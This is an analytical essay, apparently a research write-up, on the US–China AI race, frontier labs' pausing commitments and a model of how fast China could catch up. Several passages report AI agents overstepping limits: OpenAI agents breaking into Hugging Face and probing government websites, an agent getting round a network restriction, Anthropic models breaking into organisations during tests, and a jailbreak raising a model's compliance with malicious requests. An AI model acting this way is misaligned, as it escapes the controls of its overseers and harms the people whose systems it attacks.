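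The United States tightened its chip controls to keep its lead. This helped alarm Beijing, and Chinese officials concluded that their developers needed more help. When DeepSeek then succeeded, Amodei called for even tighter controls. Paul Triolo, a former American government analyst, told the Journal that an AI arms race becomes "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because neither country trusts the other to observe limits.

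### Anthropic's 2028 paper and the employees' letter

Anthropic, which is itself in the race, makes a version of the margin argument in *2028* (2026). It argues that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, private companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic wants a lead of 12–24 months, roughly two to three times the present one. To get it, the company proposes that the United States stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and act against distillation.

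The paper also gives evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In a ChinaTalk interview in February 2025, Amodei had raised concerns that DeepSeek's model would produce information about bioweapons. When CAISI, the American government's testing centre, later used a common technique for getting round refusals on an updated R1, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These tests cover misuse rather than loss of control, and agents from an American developer, OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face two months after the paper appeared.

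In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, American models are 12–24 months ahead. Democracies have time to set rules, while American companies keep releasing much stronger models and their lead is still growing, which means they are not using it up to slow down.

In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly called for preparations to slow down. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", mainly claimed that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia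 Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The letter didn't call on any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, not to pause. The experts Nolan consulted said that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

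Among the American companies, a national rule could solve this dilemma, and China is the main objection to such a rule.

### Amodei's plan and its limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and at Hugging Face a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by linking hijacked computers into a lasting network. His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

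1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

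Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities. He thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control.

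*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. If they slow down more than that, he fears, Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and perhaps gain military dominance. But the current lead of about seven months is shorter than the time he hopes to gain.

Amodei therefore wants tighter chip controls and better protection against theft. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave both countries more room to negotiate. But the swarm he fears could be 6–12 months away. To gain a full year before then, the United States would need Chinese progress to slow as well, or a larger advantage than the seven-month gap suggests. ChinaTalk and Parrack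 think the American position is stronger than it looks. Parrack thinks so because the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China.

Bauschard objects that "a lead in AI" is too vague to support the argument. One country can have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers, and an advantage matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. He also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. This second objection is weaker, because in the passage he quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and that they could dominate militarily even if they kept control.

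Bauschard is harder to answer when he cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A longer lead could therefore bring new dangers along with time for safety work.

### What Washington refused and what it signed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the objection days before Amodei's essay. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. They disagree less than it seems, because Bessent was rejecting a pause, which neither the letter nor the essay proposes. He did not say whether the United States could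 go somewhat slower.

Trump rejected that as well. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites his statement that the United States was ahead and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei thinks American companies can use up part of their lead, while Trump treats any use of it as a loss.

Yet on 29 September Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The government had accepted outside scrutiny, which barely reduces the American lead, but left out limits on the speed of development, which would reduce it somewhat.

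Companies in both countries kept releasing models. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that NDTV cites. NDTV itself counted at least 10–12 models launched or updated by the large American developers. These counts include minor variants, so they measure progress poorly, but they show no sign of restraint on either side.

By November, Amodei (2026) was outlining a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators inside companies. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and would pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, citing the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, AI's great benefits, and his belief that companies can build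 it safely. On 2 December, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI wanted to pace the frontier.

### Cause or excuse

If China's closeness caused the American refusal to slow down, Americans should have been more willing to slow down when China was further behind. There is little sign that they were. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at 12–14 months in the past and at two to three months in 2026, though most estimates for 2026 are higher. American developers didn't pause when they had the longer lead. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause proposal on the grounds that nobody could have used the time well, a reason unrelated to China.

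The argument about China is also older than R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. It also describes a full-page advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement ran the day after R1's release, so R1 can hardly have prompted it. Some people made the argument out of concern for safety. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, from 2024, warned that every month of lead would matter because countries in a tight race would abandon caution.

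Some people also use the argument against measures that would barely affect the lead. The head of a technology trade association, quoted in Lawfare, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "important in the race against China". Astral Codex Ten estimated that safety laws add 1–2% to the cost of a training run. That can't decide the race, so opponents who cite China against these laws probably have other reasons, such as cost or a dislike of regulation.

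Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, accuses technology companies of warning about AI while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Some objections to slowing down don't involve China. The discussion of David Sacks's reply to Amodei in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* covered whether product liability law is enough and the cancer cures that an eighteen-month pause would delay.

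But the government has also restricted the companies. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 it had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities. Those decisions cost the companies revenue. They are also consistent with a real fear of China, because limits on access don't stop development inside a company. The fear extends beyond people who oppose regulation. Lawfare quotes Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warning that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

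China could overtake the United States during a national slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead, so competition with China is a plausible reason for refusing one. But it looks mostly like an excuse when the proposal is for audits or modest safety laws.

### Talks between close rivals

The two governments also began to talk about AI while China was only months behind. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue. An incident channel makes most sense when both countries have systems that can do serious damage, and if China had been far behind, it would have had less to offer in return for American restraint. Still, the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier may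 have mattered more than the size of the lag, and the summit also dealt with trade.

Anthropic's 2028 paper, by contrast, predicts that talks will go best when the American lead is large. Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and later move to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Kumari, he would accept an agreement only if it had strong verification or was so limited that breaking it would give a country no decisive military advantage.

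A large American lead may also make China less willing to sign a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling as leverage for a deal that slows both countries. The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay supports Salib's premise. The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Because Amodei pairs restraint with tighter chip controls, Beijing can easily read the offer as a plan to keep China behind.

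The American think tank IFP recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. They could start work on verification before either has agreed to slow down. Without it, neither would have much reason to trust the other's promise to do so.

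## Anthropic's pause pledge and OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its precautions. In February 2026 it made part of that promise depend on how far ahead of its competitors it was. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work after accidents, although neither had a comfortable lead.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules on catastrophic risk. Early versions required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause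 in training.

In this version, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a competitor's dangerous model did not justify Anthropic releasing one too. The only exception was for an extreme emergency. If "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments. A foreign follower would not have met this condition merely by being close behind.

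The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a wider exception. If Anthropic couldn't yet protect a model well enough against theft, it would not train an equal or stronger one. It would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", which covers theft by attackers other than states. But under a footnote, if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

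Anthropic had also weakened its financial promise, and now promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. A long pause reduces a company's revenue and strains its investors' patience, so the earlier promise to plan for one was a useful sign that Anthropic was serious about pausing.

### A duty that depends on the lead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. An appendix on competitors contains a pledge to pause that depends on Anthropic having a lead. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic then defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.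 It will delay development and deployment for as long as that takes, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

What Anthropic owes therefore depends on who else is near such a model:

| Competitors | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, as long as its lead is significant |
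| Some have one or soon will, and all of them can show that the risk is contained | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Some have one or soon will, and at least one can't show this | No duty to delay |

In the last case, if Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because other developers would create that risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about their models and precautions, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on its policy, must both approve.

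The company in the opening example was seven months ahead and needed a year to fix a flaw. Under the 2023 promise, it would have to stop for the whole year if the flaw left it unable to meet its own safety rules. Under version 3.0, it could stop for a few months and then resume with the flaw unfixed, because its lead would no longer be significant. It might not have to stop at all, since a rival seven months behind may count as one that will "soon" have such a model. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant" in months, and it decides for itself when each applies.

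The second row of the table gives some support to the counterweight argument. If every close competitor is careful, Anthropic has to be at least as careful. But a single careless close competitor releases it from that duty, and a Chinese developer would have the same effect as an American one, because the appendix doesn't distinguish between American and foreign competitors.

In April 2026, in response to readers' questions, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, even if the policy didn't require it. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), numbered 3.4, keeps the lead condition and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. A competitor or customer could not hold Anthropic to this statement of attitude.

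The July version also defines "highly capable" differently. Either Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must have doubled, plausibly because of automated research. The second condition would not be met if AI made research much faster but other factors held overall progress steady. The duty to delay therefore begins late in the development of automated AI research.

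### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic explains the change in version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Here Anthropic applies the margin argument to its own future behaviour. It concedes that the situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

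Competition was only part of the explanation. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three difficulties with the old policy:

- **Unclear danger thresholds.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial remained ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.
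- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the American debate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards that one company can't build.** The research institute RAND considers its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". It expects that reaching it will take help from national security agencies.

A longer lead would not make the biological tests much clearer or persuade Congress to regulate. It might give Anthropic more time to improve its security, but it would not provide the help that RAND considers necessary. Under the old approach, a company that insisted on this level of security might have had to pause indefinitely, however far behind its competitors were. The revised policy is therefore weaker evidence that followers reduce a leader's room to pause than its lead condition alone suggests.

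Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who took significant responsibility for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

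In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic said that Anthropic employees had stated more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The critic argued that a company has not committed itself if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another critic had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause, and said that people had made career decisions based on that promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a lot.

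Karnofsky also thought the original plan could not work because there was far too little political will to slow AI down. A critic objected that companies like Anthropic help to create that will or discourage it. The critic argued that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up a safeguard, its leaders should say so loudly and tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

Karnofsky's account of the old policy fits the 2025 footnote much better than the 2023 text, in which Anthropic made only the emergency exception and expected most updates to be "incremental". Outside Anthropic, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The critics are right that the policy changed in an important way, because in 2023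 Anthropic promised to pause whatever its ordinary competitors did, and by 2026 its promise depended on what they did.

The change supports the premise that a leader would use its margin for safety, but only as a statement of intent. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping its obligations light, and nobody can yet observe whether it would delay a highly capable model if it had a long lead.

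### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have included conditions about competitors in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

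Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company presented some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if other developers ignored them. It added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules.

The idea is older than these documents. In an earlier report quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Karnofsky suggested that voluntary commitments could include "escape clauses" for when someone who ignored the commitments was close to building more capable models. He credited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, with more detailed wording.

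OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conditions depend on competitors' precautions, so a careless developer could weaken the two companies' commitments even if it was not about to take the lead. Anthropic's condition also depends on whether competitors are close. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the careless developer's, but that is a low standard if the developer has few safeguards.

Competitors can also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later blocked bioweapon requests with filters similar to its own. This is modest evidence for the counterweight argument, but Anthropic is judging its own influence, and filters are much easier to copy than a decision to stop training.

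### The first stops, July and August 2026

OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During that time it tested and strengthened the security of its research environments and extended its monitoring. It said it had paused because of recent incidents and because rapid progress in its research had made training and testing models inside the company more dangerous.

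OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. If the hold began on the day OpenAI identified its agents, it lasted 39 days.

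OpenAI said it had incurred "great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost $4–15 million. That estimate excludes the engineering work and any progress OpenAI lost because of the delay.

On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, because of the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking.

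The delay was short, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" at the launch. OpenAI had trained Astra in its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The lead condition probably didn't require these steps, because other developers were close behind. Anthropic chose to take them, as it had said in April it was free to do.

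### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced that it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. The accounts differ on the trigger, but in both, agents had exceeded their permitted limits.

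OpenAI set no date for resuming, but said it would do so once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. No restart had been reported by early October. A few days after the pause began, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

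| Company | What it held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Hugging Face break-in and rapid internal progress | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | At most about 39 days after it identified its agents, ended 28 August |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra and some work on it | Hacking ability | 27 days from announcement to first release |
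| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Accidents during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Agents exceeding their limits | Open-ended from late September |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unreliable behaviour in internal tests | Planned for October, then shelved |

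These measures affect a lead in different ways. The Astra and GPT-6.1 decisions were at least partly release delays. Holding back the largest training run while smaller ones continued was closer to pacing. The September measure was the closest to a full pause because it also covered the use of the strongest models with tools. AI companies increasingly rely on such models for their own research, so stopping that use can slow work unrelated to the next training run.

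### What rivals did in the same weeks

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*) on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model on 21 August (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before the first customers got Astra.

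On 7 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first on Artificial Analysis's index with 53 points each. Anthropic then launched Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, on 22 September. OpenAI announced its broad pause within days of that launch. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. OpenAI gave up a possible competitor to both models when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

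The release dates don't show whether rivals gained from OpenAI's restraint. Companies spend months preparing a model, so the releases of August and September came largely from work that began before the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI fell behind, the effect would appear in later models, and it would be hard to separate from differences in money, chips and ideas. Astra's strong results in September don't show that the summer's pause did OpenAI no harm, since work on that model began before the pause.

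Epoch AI found that the leading AI developer changed about every seven weeks. OpenAI's longest completed pause was shorter than that, at 39 days. If OpenAI had stopped all progress for those 39 days, a competitor improving at the frontier's recent rate would have gained about 1.5 points on Epoch's index, more than the usual margin between the leading American companies. OpenAI could therefore have lost first place, and at the usual rate the lead would have changed about seven times during a year-long stop.

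### Why they stopped with rivals so close

In the 2013 race model, a leader with a very small margin takes almost no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work anyway. One likely reason is that the model counts only a disaster that hurts everyone, whereas a company whose agents break into other people's computers may also lose customers, have to pay damages or be investigated. A company whose training environment leaks also has a practical reason to repair it before starting a larger run. These private interests can make a short stop worthwhile even if competitors keep going.

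The same reasoning may not apply to a year-long pause. In July, OpenAI knew roughly that it needed to isolate its environments better, monitor its agents more closely and strengthen their alignment training. If a model were hiding its intentions from its supervisors, nobody might know how long a fix would take. Each additional month would let competitors advance, while the company's own benefit from avoiding another embarrassing incident would probably grow more slowly. The September pause could be informative because OpenAI tied its end to safeguards instead of a deadline, but no completed pause in 2026 lasted close to a year.

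Competitors seem to have had little to do with the pauses. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause, but Hugging Face was the victim, not a frontier rival. OpenAI says it paused mainly because of accidents and the danger of its own research. The pauses show that a developer can be careful despite close followers, which weakens the strictest version of the margin argument. They are not evidence that the followers made OpenAI careful, so they don't support the counterweight argument.

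### From American competitors to national followers

The rivals most likely to overtake OpenAI during these pauses were Anthropic and Google. Even if OpenAI had stopped completely and a Chinese developer seven months behind had advanced as fast as OpenAI used to, the 39-day hold would have closed less than a fifth of the gap. As the 2013 model implies, the nearest follower, an American company, was the main constraint.

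Anthropic's lead condition is also hard to interpret. Anthropic changed its policy when several American companies were close to each other, so we can infer little from its reference to competitors about how much weight it gave to China. If American companies were all bound by the same limit, Anthropic's only close competitor might be Chinese, and it would have to decide whether seven months counted as a significant lead.

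## How long the United States could slow down before China draws level

If all American companies stopped developing AI at once, a China seven months behind would probably take longer than seven months to draw level, because much of its progress comes from following American companies. As Chinese developers approached the point where the Americans had stopped, they would have less left to copy and would depend more on their own research.

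Analysts can measure the raw lead from past test scores, but catch-up time is a forecast, and scaling01 warns that it depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

### How drafting fades after a halt

Gan models a follower that advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a. Drafting closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining capability gap G each month, so it is fast while the gap is wide and slow when the follower is close behind. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the rate

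dG/dt = −(a + δG).

If G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt, the catch-up time T* follows in three steps.

1. Add a/δ to the gap. The sum G + a/δ decays exponentially at rate δ, so after t months it equals (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt).
2. The follower draws level when G reaches zero, which means that the sum has fallen to a/δ.
3. Setting (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δT*) equal to a/δ and rearranging gives e^(δT*) = 1 + δG₀/a.

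Taking logarithms,

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u compares drafting with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, both countries were advancing by a + δG₀ a month, and the raw lead was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

(1 + u) · ln(1 + u)/u.

Without drafting, this ratio is 1, and a six-month lead gives the United States six months before China draws level. The ratio reaches 2 when u is about 3.9, which means that drafting supplies about 80% of the follower's progress.

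Suppose the follower is 6 months behind, measured in months of the leader's ordinary progress, and at first gains 1 month of progress each month, 0.8 from drafting and 0.2 from its own research. Drafting then closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month (0.8/6), and the follower catches up in ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months.

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from drafting | Monthly gain from own research | Remaining gap if own research doubles |
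|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | none |
| 12 | none | none | 0.20 | none |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

### If China did more research of its own

The last column of the table shows how a stronger Chinese effort would shorten the time the United States could slow down. Doubling China's own research, with the initial gap and the drafting rate unchanged, halves u to about 1.96. The catch-up time falls by a third, to ln(2.96)/0.133, or about eight months.

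This assumes that the extra research begins on the day of the halt. If China had doubled its research long before, it would already have narrowed the gap to about 4.5 months while the United States was still at full speed. An American halt could then last only about 6.8 months.

A halt might even cause the increase. While copying is easy, Chinese companies have good reason to devote researchers and chips to it, and once there was little new to copy, they could move both to original work. Gan's model leaves out this reaction because it fixes the follower's research programme in advance. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's scenario, hopes for the opposite reaction. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that China might slow down too, because China also wants AI development to proceed safely.

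Theft of a model's weights would matter more than either reaction, because it could close the gap in a day instead of gradually.

### Slowing down without stopping

If the leader slows to a pace ν instead of halting, the gap changes by ν − a − δG each month and settles at

(ν − a)/δ.

A leader keeps its lead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research (ν ≥ a). If it moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader first completes what it is building. In the example, the threshold is a fifth of the leader's ordinary speed. It would rise to two fifths if the follower doubled the speed of its own research.

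A government that slows its companies but keeps them above the threshold still has less time for a full stop later, if their models turn out to need one. At half speed, the six-month gap in the example shrinks towards 2.2 months of ordinary progress, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to under 7. At a quarter of the ordinary speed, the leader stays ahead but could eventually halt for only about a month and a half.

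In Gan's fuller version, computing power grows and better models speed up research. The follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. The leader stays ahead as long as it puts at least 0.86% of its computing power into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. The common domestic rule from Gan's racing model reduced that share to 0.06%, which would let the foreign follower overtake after 13.6 months.

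### Where the twelve months come from

The twelve-month figure is a judgement. The AI Futures Project estimates that the raw American lead is 4–8 months and that China would take "approximately a year" to catch up if the United States halted. It cites Chinese distillation and use of American algorithms but gives no calculation. Gan fitted a and δ to these figures, so the formula can show how a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time could both be true, but it can't confirm the twelve-month figure.

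The share of Chinese progress that comes from drafting is just as uncertain. If catching up takes 12 months, a raw lead of four months implies that drafting provides 94% of the follower's progress, and a lead of eight months, 58%. Gan's fuller version gives 81%. Nobody has measured this share directly. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, says it is complex to work out how much of China's catching up comes from distillation alone.

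According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP infers from how capabilities have grown with computing power that this advantage should produce a 13-month lead. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead close to the one analysts observe.

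A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months on IFP's figures. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to quadrupling China's computing power. This agrees with Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which tentatively concludes that distillation can have the same effect as multiplying computing power several times, though probably not ten times.

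Both estimates rely on the same experiments, in which DeepSeek trained smaller models from the Qwen family on R1's outputs, so their agreement is less reassuring. This training reduced the computing power needed by orders of magnitude on mathematics problems, but only severalfold on difficult science questions. Smaller copies also did worse on the science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion 33.8%. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and warns that models trained this way may do better on particular tests than in general use.

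IFP's compute estimate also suggests a shorter catch-up time than Gan's fitted model does. In that model, the follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. IFP's estimate gives China about 6%. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so China would have about a quarter of the leader's research speed, almost twice the 13% that Gan assumed. When Gan tries a follower that has 27% of the leader's research speed and still trails by six months, it catches up in 9.1 months.

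ChinaTalk, by contrast, suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one form of it, and thinks that unreleased models make the true lead longer than the measured one. Together, these estimates suggest that the United States could plausibly halt for 9–12 months before China draws level, provided that nobody steals the weights and China doesn't greatly expand its own research.

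| Number | Source | How solid it is |
|---|---|---|
| 7-month average lag | Epoch AI | Measured from test scores and public release dates |
| 16 times the computing power | IFP | Estimated, including chips rented abroad |
| 13-month lead without distillation | IFP | Inferred from how capability has grown with computing power |
| 6.5 months recovered by distillation | IFP | Inferred from a few experiments |
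| 4–8 month raw lead | AI Futures Project | Judgement, close to the measured lags |
| 12-month catch-up time | AI Futures Project | Judgement |
| 81% of the follower's progress from drafting | Gan | Implied by fitting the model to the lead and catch-up time |
| Research speed grows with the square root of computing power | Gan | Assumed |

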